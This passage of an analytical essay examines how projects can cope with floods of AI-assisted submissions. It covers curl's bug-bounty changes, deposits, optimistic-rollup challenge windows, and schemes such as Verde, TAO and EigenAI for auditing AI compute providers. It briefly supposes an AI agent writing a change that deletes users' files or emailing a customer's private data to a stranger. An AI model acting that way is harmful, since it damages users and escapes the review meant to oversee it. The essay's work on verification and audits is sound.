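Stenberg hoped this would remove the incentive to invent flaws, but there was already some evidence that rewards alone didn't explain the flood of reports at curl. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that also paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails. Over the same four quarters, curl's reports rose sharply while the others' stayed mostly flat or fell slightly.

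The rewards ended on 31 January 2026, and curl moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. Submissions fell substantially in February. But GitHub's system lacked features the team needed, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg wondered whether the decline was partly due to the move and whether submissions would rise again after the return.

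By 11 April, reports were arriving at a little over twice the rate of 2025, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. By May, there was more than one a day. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that slop was no longer a problem, though almost every report now involved AI. A rule that penalised AI-generated reports would by then have penalised nearly everyone, including people who were finding real flaws.

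Stenberg reported in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (2026) that curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year by November. Its bug bounty had produced 87 in almost seven years.

The most likely cause of this improvement is better AI tools, since more than twenty other open-source projects told Stenberg in April that they were also getting more reports of decent quality. Ending the rewards may have driven away some people who were only after money, but nobody can separate the effects, because curl changed its platform twice within about a month, just as the tools were improving. A project can stop paying and still receive more reports than its maintainers can handle, as curl did.

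It also shows a limit of refundable deposits. They discourage bad reports, but by mid-2026 curl's main problem was the number of good ones. About 43% of reports that year described a real bug that was not a security flaw, according to Stenberg in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Whether the sender of such a report should lose the deposit depends on the test the project sets. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for security flaws, sent curl 45 vulnerability reports at the project's request. The maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 described ordinary bugs, three described no bug at all, and following the advice in the last would have created the flaw it warned about. If curl had kept a $100 deposit for every report that was not a vulnerability, it would have charged $3,600 for the 36 useful bug reports. Keeping deposits only for the four worthless reports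 would have brought in $400 and done almost nothing to reduce the load.

Stenberg has since tried to share out the work and reduce it. On 26 October, curl began to handle minor and moderate flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them, as Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026). The maintainers have also raised the standard for calling something a vulnerability. Handling flaws in public gives attackers a little more time to exploit them, but Stenberg accepts this because the team could not keep up.

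### Whether finders would sell or keep quiet

Bounties exist to persuade people to report flaws to the developers rather than sell them to someone who would exploit them, and the main objection to charging for reports is that it weakens this incentive. A Hacker News commenter made this point about curl in January 2026, arguing that someone who has to pay, with no guarantee of a refund even for a good report, has less reason to choose the developers over another buyer.

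The size of the effect depends on how much the finder expects to earn. Suppose a researcher cares only about money and thinks a report has a 50% chance of earning $2,000. The researcher would sell the flaw elsewhere for anything over $1,000 if reporting were free, or anything over $900 if it carried a $100 fee. The fee therefore changes the decision only if another buyer offers between $900 and $1,000. For a critical flaw worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, an offer is unlikely to fall within such a narrow range. A $100 fee matters more for a minor flaw, but few people would want to buy one. Many finders would also refuse to sell to criminals at any price.

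By this reasoning, ending the rewards gives finders a stronger reason to sell than a deposit does. curl took away payments of up to almost $5,000, while a $100 deposit would have cost an honest finder little or nothing. Stenberg acknowledged in 2025 that curl might lose some highly skilled professionals, but some bug hunters supported the change. Joshua Rogers, who is known for finding bugs with AI, thought it was a great idea, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*. In September 2026, after the rewards had ended, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time. In rare conditions, it could have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. Anthropic has other reasons to report flaws, though, and nobody can count the flaws that others kept to themselves.

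People who find a flaw and say nothing are probably a bigger risk than people who sell it. Someone who notices a flaw while doing other work may not want a reward or own any cryptocurrency. If reporting it requires a wallet, a payment and a working demonstration, the easiest choice is to forget about it. A charge could also put off researchers who have an important but uncertain lead, especially if they don't trust the company to judge it fairly.

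Refunding the deposit partly addresses this objection. Under Cantina's rules, an honest researcher loses the deposit only if someone misjudges the report, so a deposit deters reporting much less than a burned fee does. But the researcher still needs the money up front and has to trust the judge.

Higher rewards also help honest finders, but they attract more speculation. With a $100 fee, doubling a $1,000 reward raises the profit of a researcher who is right 60% of the time from $500 to $1,100 per report, before other costs, but it lowers the threshold from 10% to 5%, halving the fee's deterrent effect. Doubling both the reward and the fee raises the profit to $1,000 and keeps the threshold at 10%. Firedancer's temporary bonus raised the reward but not the fee. Raising both is better when researchers can afford the larger fee.

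A programme can also waive the charge for proven researchers. Sherlock allows individual bounties to make exceptions to the deposit, and GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July 2026 (Hale, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, 2026). Private schemes usually admit researchers by invitation, so they can do without a charge. This spares the people whose reports a company would most regret losing, but not newcomers. Stenberg says that most reports to a project like curl come from people who have never sent it one before, so most of its submitters would still have to pay.

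## Accepting work unless someone challenges it

If every submission requires a deposit, reviewers still have to examine enough of the work to decide who gets the money back. An institution can instead accept everything provisionally, allow a fixed period for objections, and have reviewers examine only what someone disputes. The submitter's bond stays at risk until the period ends. Blockchain developers have built the most elaborate version of this arrangement, called an optimistic rollup.

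### How an optimistic rollup works

The thousands of computers that maintain the Ethereum blockchain all repeat every calculation so that nobody has to trust anyone else's result. This makes each calculation expensive. A rollup moves most of the work to an operator, who runs the transactions on its own machines and posts the result to Ethereum with a bond. The transactions are public, so anyone can rerun them. If nobody objects within a fixed challenge window, Ethereum treats the result as final. Such rollups are called "optimistic" because results are presumed to be right. The three leading ones, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, secured over $30 billion in February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025).

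If a challenger reruns the transactions and gets a different result, Ethereum can't settle the dispute by rerunning everything, because the purpose of the rollup was to avoid that work. But the two sides agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one, so their computations must first differ at some step. To find it, the operator commits to the state of the computation at the halfway point, using a hash as a short fingerprint. If the challenger agrees with that state, the first disagreement lies in the second half, and otherwise it lies in the first. They repeat this on the remaining half until one step is left. A program on Ethereum then carries out that step, and whoever claimed a different outcome loses the dispute. Evidence that lets an adjudicator confirm an error with so little computation is called a fraud proof.

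A computation of a billion steps takes about 30 rounds, because 2³⁰ is just over a billion, and one a thousand times longer takes only ten more. Arbitrum's *BoLD* describes a system that can handle 2²⁶ blocks of transactions with up to 2⁴² steps in each, which would take 68 halvings. The two sides first find the disputed block, then a stretch of about eight million steps within it, and finally the single step they disagree on. One honest challenger can defeat any number of dishonest opponents, because Ethereum settles the dispute by checking that step, not by counting votes.

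The method is older than rollups. In 2013, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published a scheme called refereed delegation, in which a client sends the same job to several servers and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement. The client gets the right answer if even one server is honest, whereas a majority vote would require most of them to be. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) traces the line from this work to Arbitrum, whose designers described it in 2018. The main difference is that a client using refereed delegation hires at least two servers for every job, while a rollup needs only one operator and relies on other people to rerun the transactions for their own reasons.

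### Windows and bonds in use

On Arbitrum One, the main Arbitrum chain, the window lasts 6.4 days. An operator posts a bond of 3,600 ether (ETH), or $7.2 million at an illustrative $2,000 per ETH. The bond carries over from one result to the next. The two finer levels of a dispute require further bonds of 555 and 79 ETH. According to Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ*, the first bond is so large because an attacker willing to lose it could delay a group of withdrawals by about a week. Honest participants get their bonds back. Defenders who posted challenge bonds share 1% of what the losers forfeit, and the rest goes to a common treasury.

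Optimism's software requires a bond for each move in a dispute. Under the default settings in Optimism's *Fault proofs reference*, the bond starts at 0.08 ETH and grows by about 9.5% at each level, reaching 60 ETH at the deepest. The two sides together would post about 691 ETH in a dispute that reached that level. The rising bonds make it expensive to persist with a bad objection while keeping it cheap to raise one. Each side has 3.5 days in total to make its moves, as on a chess clock, and withdrawals take at least seven days.

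In *Stage 1 update*, the rollup-monitoring site L2BEAT explains that a rollup's customary seven-day window allows one day for the dispute and about six for Ethereum's users to recover if attackers seize the network and block the challenger's messages. L2BEAT has since cut the minimum window for its middle security rating to five days. Arbitrum's window is 6.4 days because its setting assumed a new Ethereum block every 13 seconds, and blocks now arrive every 12. A software project has no such network to defend, so its window should depend on how long people need to notice and examine a change.

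Base has stopped relying on challenges. On 26 May 2026, according to L2BEAT, it activated a system that requires a proof with every result, either an attestation from secure hardware or a cryptographic proof. Base had found that a dispute could take dozens of transactions, that the program for checking a single step was hard to maintain, and that honest defenders might need hundreds of ETH. According to Base, a result now becomes final after five days with one kind of proof and after one day with both. Waiting for challenges made sense when checking every result was too expensive, but Base can now afford to check them all.

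### Fifty hours instead of 500

The hypothetical project with 1,000 AI-written changes a week would need 500 hours to review them all, but its reviewers have only 100. Suppose it accepts every change provisionally and people dispute 1% of them. A dispute takes longer than an ordinary review because the adjudicator has to reproduce the alleged problem and consider both sides' arguments. If each dispute takes five hours, the ten take 50 hours, a tenth of the time needed to review everything.

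This saving depends on the dispute rate. If people disputed 10% of changes, the project would spend 500 hours and save nothing. It runs out of reviewer time at a dispute rate of 2%, which is also the share of changes with a serious defect. Reviewers would therefore have just enough time to handle a dispute about every defective change if nobody challenged a sound one. If half of all challenges were mistaken, catching all 20 defects would take 40 disputes and 200 hours. Requiring challengers to post a bond helps limit mistaken challenges.

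With only ten disputes, at least ten of the 20 defective changes become final. Catching the other ten would still be better than random review, which uses all 100 hours and finds four defects on average. But it would require challengers to pick only defective changes and adjudicators to decide every case correctly.

The 50 hours also leave out the time challengers spend checking changes. If they spend half an hour reading each change, they use up the 500 hours that the project saved. Rollups avoid most of this work because computers do the checking. People who run an Arbitrum node already compute the correct result, and by default the software warns them if someone posts a different one. Arbitrum estimates the computing cost of the most demanding stage of a dispute at about $2.50. Challengers can't check a pull request this way because they have no correct copy to compare it with.

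*Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that even for rollups, the arrangement depends on at least one honest and diligent checker, and that challengers who almost never find an error may stop looking. A project that accepts code this way also needs, for each defective change, someone who can recognise the defect, looks at the change before the window closes, and expects the adjudicator to agree.

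### Work that a computer can repeat

Training or running an AI model is a computation, so it suits this method well. A customer who rents computers for the job usually can't tell whether the provider used the agreed model or trained it for as long as promised. The customer could find out by rerunning the job, but may not have the computers to do it.

Verde, which Arun and colleagues built for this situation, follows refereed delegation. The customer gives the same job to at least two providers. If their results differ, a referee, who can be the customer, narrows down the disagreement in two phases:

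1. **Finding the training step.** The providers save copies of the model at intervals during training and send the referee a hash of each. They rerun only the first interval that ends in different hashes, this time saving copies more often, and continue until they reach a single step. With 20 copies at each level, a provider reruns less than 6% of the job. With 100 copies, it reruns about 1%, but the storage needed for a model with eight billion parameters grows from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.
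2. **Finding the operation.** Within that step, the referee looks for the first operation, such as a matrix multiplication, where the providers' records differ. If they agree on the inputs but not the output, the referee recomputes that operation alone. This takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

If every provider cheats in a different way, the referee exposes all but one of them and accepts the last one's wrong answer. If they all submit the same wrong answer, there is no dispute to settle.

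Two honest providers can get different hashes because of rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add numbers in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that makes every chip add in the same order, but this slows the work. The last column of the table shows the total computing time for training with two providers, compared with one provider using ordinary software.

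| Model and chip | Extra time to run | Extra time to train | Total training cost, two providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters), A100 | 84% | 312% | 8.2 times |
| Llama (1 billion), A100 | 58% | 67% | 3.3 times |
| Llama (1 billion), T4, an older chip | 218% | 374% | 9.5 times |
| Llama (8 billion), A100 with more memory | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) | 4.5 times |

Arun and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that producing a cryptographic proof took at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself, so even the worst figure here compares well. But they tested RepOps only on single chips and 32-bit numbers. Developers usually run large models on many chips and with less precise numbers, which RepOps did not yet support.

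A system can also tolerate small differences instead of eliminating them. *TAO* (Yao, Su et al., 2025) measures how much the output of each operation normally varies between chips, and lets a challenger open a dispute when a difference exceeds that range. This added only 0.3% to the response time of an eight-billion-parameter model. However, the tolerance leaves some room for cheating. When the final check used theoretical limits on rounding error, up to 2.4% of simulated attacks on that model succeeded. None succeeded against the measured limits, which are hundreds of times tighter, but enforcing those requires a vote by a small committee with an honest majority. The system therefore gives up part of the advantage of refereed delegation, in which one honest participant is enough.

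*EigenAI* (2026) also uses a committee, but its members rerun the model and check for an exact match. To make that possible, each request specifies the type of chip, the software versions and the random seed.

These methods can confirm where an output came from but not whether it is any good. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish doubts about whether a program really produced an output from doubts about whether the program does what its user intended. If an AI agent writes a change that deletes users' files, recomputation can show that a certain model wrote it in response to a certain prompt, but a maintainer rarely needs to know that. Recomputation is more useful when a contributor makes a claim that takes a lot of computation to check, such as that a training run reached a certain score. Most software tests take so little computation that a project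 can run them on every change, without waiting for anyone to object.

### Work with no step to recompute

Two maintainers can agree on what every line of a change does and still disagree about whether the change belongs in the project. Repeatedly halving the change to find the disputed line can't settle this, because the disagreement doesn't begin at any single line.

*Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes repeated rounds of judgment instead. Someone publishes a task with its requirements, and a submitter posts a bond and delivers the work. During a challenge window, anyone can post their own bond and present evidence that the work is wrong. One or more adjudicators, who also have money at stake, then decide the dispute. Their ruling has its own challenge window, and anyone who disagrees can take it to new adjudicators. The process ends when a result or a ruling goes unchallenged.

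Shi and Joo argue that nobody will gain by cheating if

B > F/P,

where B is the bond, F is the cost of making a challenge, and P is the estimated chance that the work contains an error. In other words, a challenger's average winnings, PB, must exceed the cost. If checking a change takes $50 of an engineer's time and 2% of changes are defective, the bond has to be more than $2,500. If only one change in a thousand is defective, it has to be more than $50,000. The better the work, the larger the bond needed to make checking worthwhile. An AI tool that could do the same check for $1 would reduce these bonds to $50 and $1,000.

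The formula assumes that a successful challenger receives the whole bond. If challengers received 1% of it, as Arbitrum's defenders do, the bond would have to be 100 times as large. Arbitrum keeps the reward low because a larger one could let an attacker profit by taking both sides of a dispute.

Cheating can also be profitable even when the bond satisfies the inequality. Shi and Joo use P for both the chance that the work contains an error and the chance that someone catches a submitter who cheats, but these can be very different. Suppose the bond is $3,000, which satisfies the inequality when 2% of changes are defective, and challengers catch one bad change in ten. A submitter who gains $500 each time a bad change gets through would lose an average of $300 per bad change in forfeited bonds but gain an average of $450. The bond has to be large enough to outweigh the submitter's gain, which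 does not appear in the inequality. If profitable challenges attracted enough challengers to catch nearly every bad change, cheating would become rare and challenging would stop being profitable.

It is also unclear how much the appeals help. Each round of a rollup dispute narrows the question until a machine can answer it, while each appeal in Operator puts much the same question to different adjudicators. Suppose that each adjudicator is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. If the loser always appeals until a fixed limit, the final ruling is the last adjudicator's, so it is right 80% of the time however many came before. If people appeal only against wrong rulings, one appeal raises the accuracy to 96% and a second to 99.2%.

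Bonds make the better outcome more likely, since anyone who appeals against a correct ruling will probably lose money. Appeals can therefore work well when outsiders can recognise a wrong ruling and the next adjudicators are likely to agree with them. They don't help with mistakes that most adjudicators share, because anyone who appealed would probably lose money. Shi and Joo recognise this danger and call for adjudicators with independent views. Appeals also take time. If five of the example's ten disputes each went to one five-hour appeal, the total would rise from 50 hours to 75.

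The argument assumes that whenever a result is wrong, at least one participant can detect and demonstrate the error at finite cost. Shi and Joo accept that this restricts the protocol to tasks where errors are practical to demonstrate, and they report no trial of it. In their open-source example, the maintainer specifies the desired change and supplies tests in advance, and a challenger can win the bond by finding an input that makes the new code misbehave. Judging an unsolicited pull request is quite different, because nobody has written a specification for it.

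Still, a failing test has some of the advantages of a fraud proof. One example is enough to show that something is broken, and a maintainer may be able to run it in minutes. If half of the ten disputes came with a test and took 15 minutes each, the total would fall from 50 hours to about 26. Runnable demonstrations did not keep invalid reports out of Firedancer's contest, so a person would still have to decide whether the behaviour was a defect. Tests also cannot show that a change is needlessly complicated or that nobody will want to maintain it.

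### Harm before the window closes

A rollup can leave a false result standing for days because withdrawing money to Ethereum, the most damaging action, has to wait until the relevant result is final. People can go on trading within the rollup in the meantime. If a challenge succeeds, nobody can withdraw money based on the false result. Users in a hurry can have an intermediary advance the funds.

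A software project can do something similar by delaying when a change reaches users. Under Shi and Joo's proposal, the project merges a change only after the window closes. It could also merge changes into a development version immediately and release them later. Both methods protect users from defects that someone finds in time, but they do not fully protect the maintainers. Malicious code may run on a project's machines as soon as the automated tests start, and reverting the change afterwards does not recover a stolen password.

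With 1,000 changes a week and a seven-day challenge window, about 1,000 changes are provisional at any moment, and many may depend on one another. If a challenge succeeds on the sixth day, the maintainers may have to rework everything built on the rejected change. A one-day window would leave only about 143 changes provisional, but would give challengers much less time. Urgent security fixes fit the scheme badly because holding one for a week leaves users exposed to a known flaw, while releasing it immediately gives up the protection of the window. A reviewer should check such a fix before release.

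Other actions can't be provisional at all. Once an AI agent has emailed a customer's private data to a stranger, a successful challenge can't bring it back. Let p be the chance of a serious error, H the harm that nobody can undo, and k the cost of a review that would catch the error. Reviewing first is cheaper when

pH > k.

If a submission has a 2% chance of error and a review costs $50, the review costs less than the expected harm whenever an error would cause more than $2,500 in irreversible harm. A bond may make errors less likely, but once the harm is done, forfeiting the bond helps the victims only if they receive the money. A submitter who gains more than the bond from the harm still profits after forfeiting it.

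The project in the example could combine the two approaches. If disputes take 50 of its 100 reviewer hours, the other 50 are enough to review 100 changes before acceptance, a tenth of those that arrive. The project would have to choose which changes to review before anyone had read them.

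## Making sure that someone checks

A challenge window protects a project only if someone checks the work before the window closes. If bonds keep every submitter honest, challengers find nothing and earn nothing, so they stop checking, and cheating becomes profitable again. Luu and colleagues named this problem the verifier's dilemma in 2015.

The dilemma first came up with the computers that add new transactions to a blockchain. They compete for rewards, and a computer that stops to check the others' work falls behind and isn't paid for checking. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, blame the dilemma for a split that temporarily derailed Bitcoin on 4 July 2015. Optimistic rollups have the same weakness. Anyone may check the results on Arbitrum, but Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *One Node, Two Roles*, point out that checkers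 typically earn nothing while every result is right. They put the cost of running the software at about $1 an hour. Tying up the 3,600 ETH stake, which they value at about $9.8 million, costs another $56 an hour at 5% interest.

### The inspection game

A simple game shows how much checking and cheating to expect. A submitter gains G if a deliberately faulty change gets through, and loses a stake S if a challenger finds the fault. Checking a change costs the challenger C, and finding a fault earns the challenger aS, a share of the stake. The project burns the rest, so that submitters can't recover the whole stake by challenging themselves from a second account.

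Neither player can do the same thing every time. If the challenger always checked, the submitter would never cheat, and the checks would waste money. If the challenger never checked, the submitter would always cheat, and checking would become profitable. In the only equilibrium, the submitter cheats at random and the challenger checks at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing.

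Let x be the share of changes that the challenger checks. The submitter is indifferent between cheating and honesty when

(1 − x)G = xS, so x = G/(G + S).

Let f be the share of changes that are faulty. The challenger is indifferent between checking and not checking when

f × aS = C, so f = C/(aS).

The first result also gives the deterrence condition: cheating loses money on average if the chance of being caught exceeds G/(G + S).

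Suppose G is $500, S is $4,500, C is $20 and a is one half. The challenger checks 10% of changes, and about 0.9% of changes are faulty. At $100 an hour, $20 buys 12 minutes of an engineer's time. In the hypothetical project with 1,000 changes a week, challengers would spend 20 hours checking 100 changes. About nine of the 1,000 changes would be faulty, and eight of those would get through.

The gain from cheating, G, does not affect the fault rate. If G doubles to $1,000, the challenger checks 18% of changes instead of 10%, but the fault rate stays at 0.9%. The cost of checking sets the fault rate, because challengers keep looking only while there are enough faults to pay for their time. If a check took half an hour and cost $50, 2.2% of changes would be faulty. If an AI tool could do it for $1, the figure would be 0.04%, and it would reach zero only if checking were free.

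A larger stake reduces faults, but it also discourages checking. Doubling S to $9,000 halves the fault rate to 0.44% and cuts the checking rate to about 5%. The share of changes that are faulty and get through, f(1 − x) = C/(a(G + S)), falls from 0.8% to 0.42%. That may still be too many, since the harm to users can be far greater than the submitter's gain.

### Mistakes, deposits and rival challengers

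The game leaves out the challenger's own deposit. A challenger who never makes a mistake loses only the use of the money for a while. But if a challenger wrongly disputes 1% of the sound changes they check and loses a $500 deposit each time, each check costs about $5 more and the fault rate rises to 1.1%. A deposit that prevents frivolous disputes therefore lets a few more faults through.

Some challengers have a reason to check besides the prize. In *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, Mamageishvili and Felten (2023) solve the same game for a challenger who loses L if a fault goes undetected. The fault rate then becomes C/(aS + L) in the notation used here. If the challenger is a company that uses the software and would lose $2,250 from an undetected fault, the fault rate halves to 0.44%. Mamageishvili and Felten also expect real systems to be safer than the game predicts, because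 some people check out of goodwill or to protect their reputation.

Honest mistakes make checking more worthwhile. In the hypothetical project, 2% of changes have a serious defect. If submitters forfeit the stake for any of these, a $20 check earns $45 on average, so challengers have reason to check everything even if nobody cheats. The dilemma arises when submitters become careful. At an honest defect rate of 0.5%, a check earns only about $11, so challengers have no reason to check until deliberate faults bring the total defect rate back to 0.9%.

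Adding challengers doesn't necessarily help, because they have to share the prize. Mamageishvili and Felten give the example of a rollup that holds $1 billion, with a $1 million deposit behind each result and a checking cost of $1. A single challenger checks 99.9% of the time, and about 0.9 results in a million are false. With 12 challengers, each checks only 44% of the time. The chance that at least one of them checks is still 99.9%, but the rate of false results rises to 5.3 in a million. In the software example, checks are so rare that challengers seldom have to share the prize. Ten challengers would raise the fault rate only from 0.89% to 0.93%.

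These results are about people who care only about money and know all the figures. Nobody has tested the results on the review of code or papers.

### Planted errors

A system's designer can keep challengers looking by planting errors for them to find. Mamageishvili and Felten note that a checker would look every time if the designer posted false results slightly more often than the equilibrium fault rate. In the software example, that means planting defects in about nine of the 1,000 changes and paying $2,250 for each one a challenger finds.

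TrueBit, a system for outsourcing computation that Teutsch and Reitwießner designed, uses this idea. They reject two simpler schemes. Paying people to check gives them no reason to check properly, and paying only for errors gives them no reason to start unless they expect to find some. TrueBit therefore forces an error in about one task in 1,000 and pays a jackpot to whoever reports it:

1. The person who does the computation commits to two answers, one right and one wrong, by publishing a hash of each.
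2. A random number that nobody could have known in advance, combined with a secret number that this person chose earlier, determines whether to put forward the wrong answer.
3. Challengers check the answer and decide whether to dispute it. They can't tell whether an error is forced, because they don't know the secret number.
4. After the deadline, the person reveals the secret. If the error was forced, they lose nothing and supply the right answer, and the challenger wins the jackpot.

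If a check costs $20, a jackpot that comes up once in 1,000 tasks has to be at least $20,000. The hypothetical project would plant one defect a week and budget about $1 million a year for prizes. Nine smaller prizes would have to add up to the same amount, because the prizes have to cover the cost of checking all 1,000 changes. At 12 minutes each, the checks take 200 hours a week.

TrueBit's costs are higher still because it needs several checkers for each task. Teutsch and Reitwießner describe an attacker who finds a forced error and reports it from a hundred accounts. The jackpot shrinks rapidly as reports increase, so the honest challengers get almost nothing. After they give up, the attacker submits a false answer that nobody checks. Teutsch and Reitwießner recommend that challengers pick tasks at random and that the system pay for about six per task. Even if the attacker controls one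 of the six, a false answer has less than a 1% chance of getting past the other five. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that users would have to pay a tax of 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation. They chose these figures by reasoning, and say that experiments would be needed to find the best tax rate.

Occasional jackpots also provide an unsteady income. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes dropping them. Several people would do each computation, and each would submit a fingerprint of every intermediate step mixed with a private secret, as evidence that they had worked independently. Even a perfect check of this kind confirms only that a computation followed its program. In January 2026, attackers took $26.6 million from Truebit through a flaw in the code of a five-year-old contract, according to The Block's *Truebit's native token TRU plunges 99.9% after $26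 million exploit* (2026).

Planted errors are harder to use in code review than in TrueBit. A forced error in TrueBit can be any wrong answer, since only its hash is visible at first, but a planted bug has to look like one that a real contributor might have written. If the planted bugs have a recognisable style, challengers will learn to look for that style and miss other bugs. Someone also has to write the bugs, keep a secret list of them and remove every one before release. In return, planted bugs give the project a way to measure how good its challengers are. If challengers find six of nine planted bugs, they probably miss about a third of similar real ones.

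### Watchers who prove that they looked

A project could instead pay people to check and make them prove that they did. Mamageishvili and Felten describe a way to do this for computations. The submitter announces the job but withholds the answer. Each watcher computes the answer and hashes it with a number that only the watcher and the submitter know. If the hash is below a set threshold, the watcher must respond; otherwise, the watcher must stay silent. A watcher who skipped the computation can't tell which to do, and loses a deposit if they guess wrong.

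Suppose that a check costs $20, a correct response earns $400 and a mistake costs $1,600. Leaving aside the small cost of responding, a watcher who has to respond more than 1% of the time is better off checking than guessing that no response is needed. But at 1%, the watcher earns an average of $4 for each $20 check, so nobody would take the job. The watcher has to respond at least 5% of the time to earn back the $20. The threat of a penalty can make watchers check even with very few tests, but the system still has to pay them for all their work. Mamageishvili and Felten prove that every watcher then checks every result, and that the system pays each watcher, on average, at least the cost of a check per result.

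*Looking for Attention* proposes a simpler test for rollups. A program occasionally picks one validator (someone registered to check results) and requires them to submit two hashes that together produce the fingerprint of the latest result. A validator who has done the computation already has them. In the paper's model, everyone checks and nobody cheats even if tests occur in fewer than 1% of periods and the penalty is below $1,000. This mathematical result depends on checking being cheap. If a check cost $20 and each person faced a 1% chance of a test, the penalty would have to exceed $2,000. A validator could also copy the two hashes from someone who had done the computation.

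Copying is a wider problem with paid watching. If a rollup pays each registered watcher, one operator can run the computation once and register many times. Anchuri and colleagues calculate when this stops being worthwhile. Let c be the hourly cost of running the software and d the extra cost of each additional identity. If the total reward never falls as more identities join, the largest number of operators who will each stick to one identity is

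1 + 2d/c.

On Arbitrum One, c is about $1 and d would be about $0.91, so the rollup could support only two independent watchers this way. Requiring a proof that takes 16 times as much computing would raise the limit to 29, but the extra computing would only make false identities more expensive. The rollup could also cut the total reward once more than a target number join, which could support 30 watchers at the original cost but wouldn't guarantee 30 separate operators. If the total reward were fixed at $90 an hour up to that target, 15 operators with two identities each would also be a stable outcome. Each operator would then make $3.18 an hour, compared with $1.09 if 30 operators had one identity each.

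All these tests require an answer that someone can get only by doing the work, and human review has no such answer. Asking reviewers to summarise a change or explain its riskiest line doesn't show that they read it, because a chatbot can do both for them. A planted error is a better test because reviewers have to find it to pass.

### Random audits

A random audit is a full check of a contribution picked by chance, whether or not anyone has challenged it. Unlike challengers, auditors earn a wage whether or not they find faults, so they have a reason to keep checking even when faults are rare. The project can commit to an audit rate above G/(G + S). In the example, auditing slightly more than 10% of changes makes deliberate cheating unprofitable.

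The table compares the remedies for one week of the hypothetical project, assuming that each check takes 12 minutes, checkers never miss a fault and submitters cheat only when cheating is profitable.

| | Changes checked | Hours | Deliberate faults | Cost to the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challengers paid from forfeited stakes | 100 | 20 | 9 (8 get through) | None |
| Planted errors | 1,000 | 200 | None | $20,000 |
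| One paid watcher per change | 1,000 | 200 | None | $20,000 |
| Random audits | Just over 100 | Just over 20 | None | Just over $2,000 |

Audits take almost the same number of hours as voluntary challenges but eliminate deliberate faults, because the checking continues even when there is nothing to find. A proper review takes half an hour, so audits would need about 50 hours. Planted errors or watchers would need 500, as much as reviewing everything. A project could reduce that by using them on a random tenth of its changes, but this would be another way of paying for audits.

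If a rollup holds $1 billion that could be stolen and requires a $1 million deposit, it would have to audit more than 99.9% of results to deter theft. Occasional audits suit an institution that receives many contributions, each of which can do limited damage, but a rollup has relatively few results to check and a single false one could cost it everything, so it needs someone to check them all.

A larger stake reduces the audit work. With G at $500 and half-hour checks, the project needs 250 hours of audits a week if the stake is $500, 50 hours if it is $4,500, and 5 hours if it is $49,500. But the chance of being caught has to be higher if submitters keep their gain after being caught. For example, someone who saves $500 by not testing their code keeps that saving even if an auditor finds the bug. The chance then has to exceed G/S, which is 11.1% for a $4,500 stake.

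The project also has to keep auditing after audits have deterred cheating. By then they turn up only honest mistakes, and maintainers with a long queue will be tempted to skip a few. If a public random number drawn after submission determines which changes are audited, submitters can't predict an audit and outsiders can see whether the maintainers carried it out. These random audits also give the project an unbiased estimate of how many defects it accepts, which challenges can't provide because nobody knows how many defects the challengers missed.

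### Audits and deposits in TAO and EigenAI

Two systems for checking the output of AI models combine challenges with audits. In TAO, which accepts small rounding differences between chips, anyone can challenge an output, and the system also audits some at random. If the two channels cover shares φ꜀ and φ of outputs without overlap, and a check misses a false output with probability m, the chance of catching a cheat is

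(φ + φ꜀)(1 − m).

Yao and colleagues give the example of a 5% target. If checks miss one false output in 1,000, audits and challenges together have to cover 5.005% of outputs.

Both the provider who runs the model and the challenger post deposits. A challenger who is wrong loses theirs. Users pay for audits through their fees, while challengers bear their own costs and receive a share of the provider's forfeited deposit if they win. The amount that a dishonest provider forfeits must outweigh the gain from cheating, make a successful challenge profitable, and cover the pay of the committee that conducts a successful audit.

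For example, suppose an honest run costs $1 and a provider can save 80 cents by using a smaller model. With a 5% chance of detection and no false accusations, the penalty has to exceed $16. If a rerun and a dispute cost a challenger $1 each, and the challenger gets half the penalty, a successful challenge is profitable at any penalty above $4. If each of five committee members needs $1, and the committee receives 30% of the penalty, the penalty has to be at least $16.67. A $17 deposit meets all three conditions.

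But the condition for challengers covers only those who already know that an output is false, and finding that out requires rerunning the job. With a $17 penalty, a successful challenger makes $7.50 after the cost of the dispute, so rerunning jobs at random for $1 each pays only if more than 13% of them are false. Yao and colleagues treat the challenge rate as fixed, but the inspection game implies that it will fall towards zero when cheating is rare. The safe choice is to set the audit rate high enough to deter cheating without any challengers. If all five committee members reran each audited job, a 5% audit rate would add 25 cents to the cost of a $1 job, compared with $1 or $2 for running every job two or three times.

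Yao and colleagues found that a dispute took the challenger between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computing as running the model once. In tests on 1,000 honest inputs, their system never raised a dispute when it used limits based on measured differences between chips. However, they assumed the rate of voluntary challenges and the honesty of most committee members.

EigenAI allows a small first check, called a light audit, in which a user or watchdog asks a few randomly chosen members of the network to rerun a request. These members cannot punish anyone, but if their result differs from the original, someone can file a full challenge. A larger committee then reruns the request and takes the provider's stake unless at least two thirds of its members confirm the original output. A light audit therefore deters cheating only if someone files a challenge when the results differ. *EigenAI* suggests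 paying small bounties for light audits out of usage fees.

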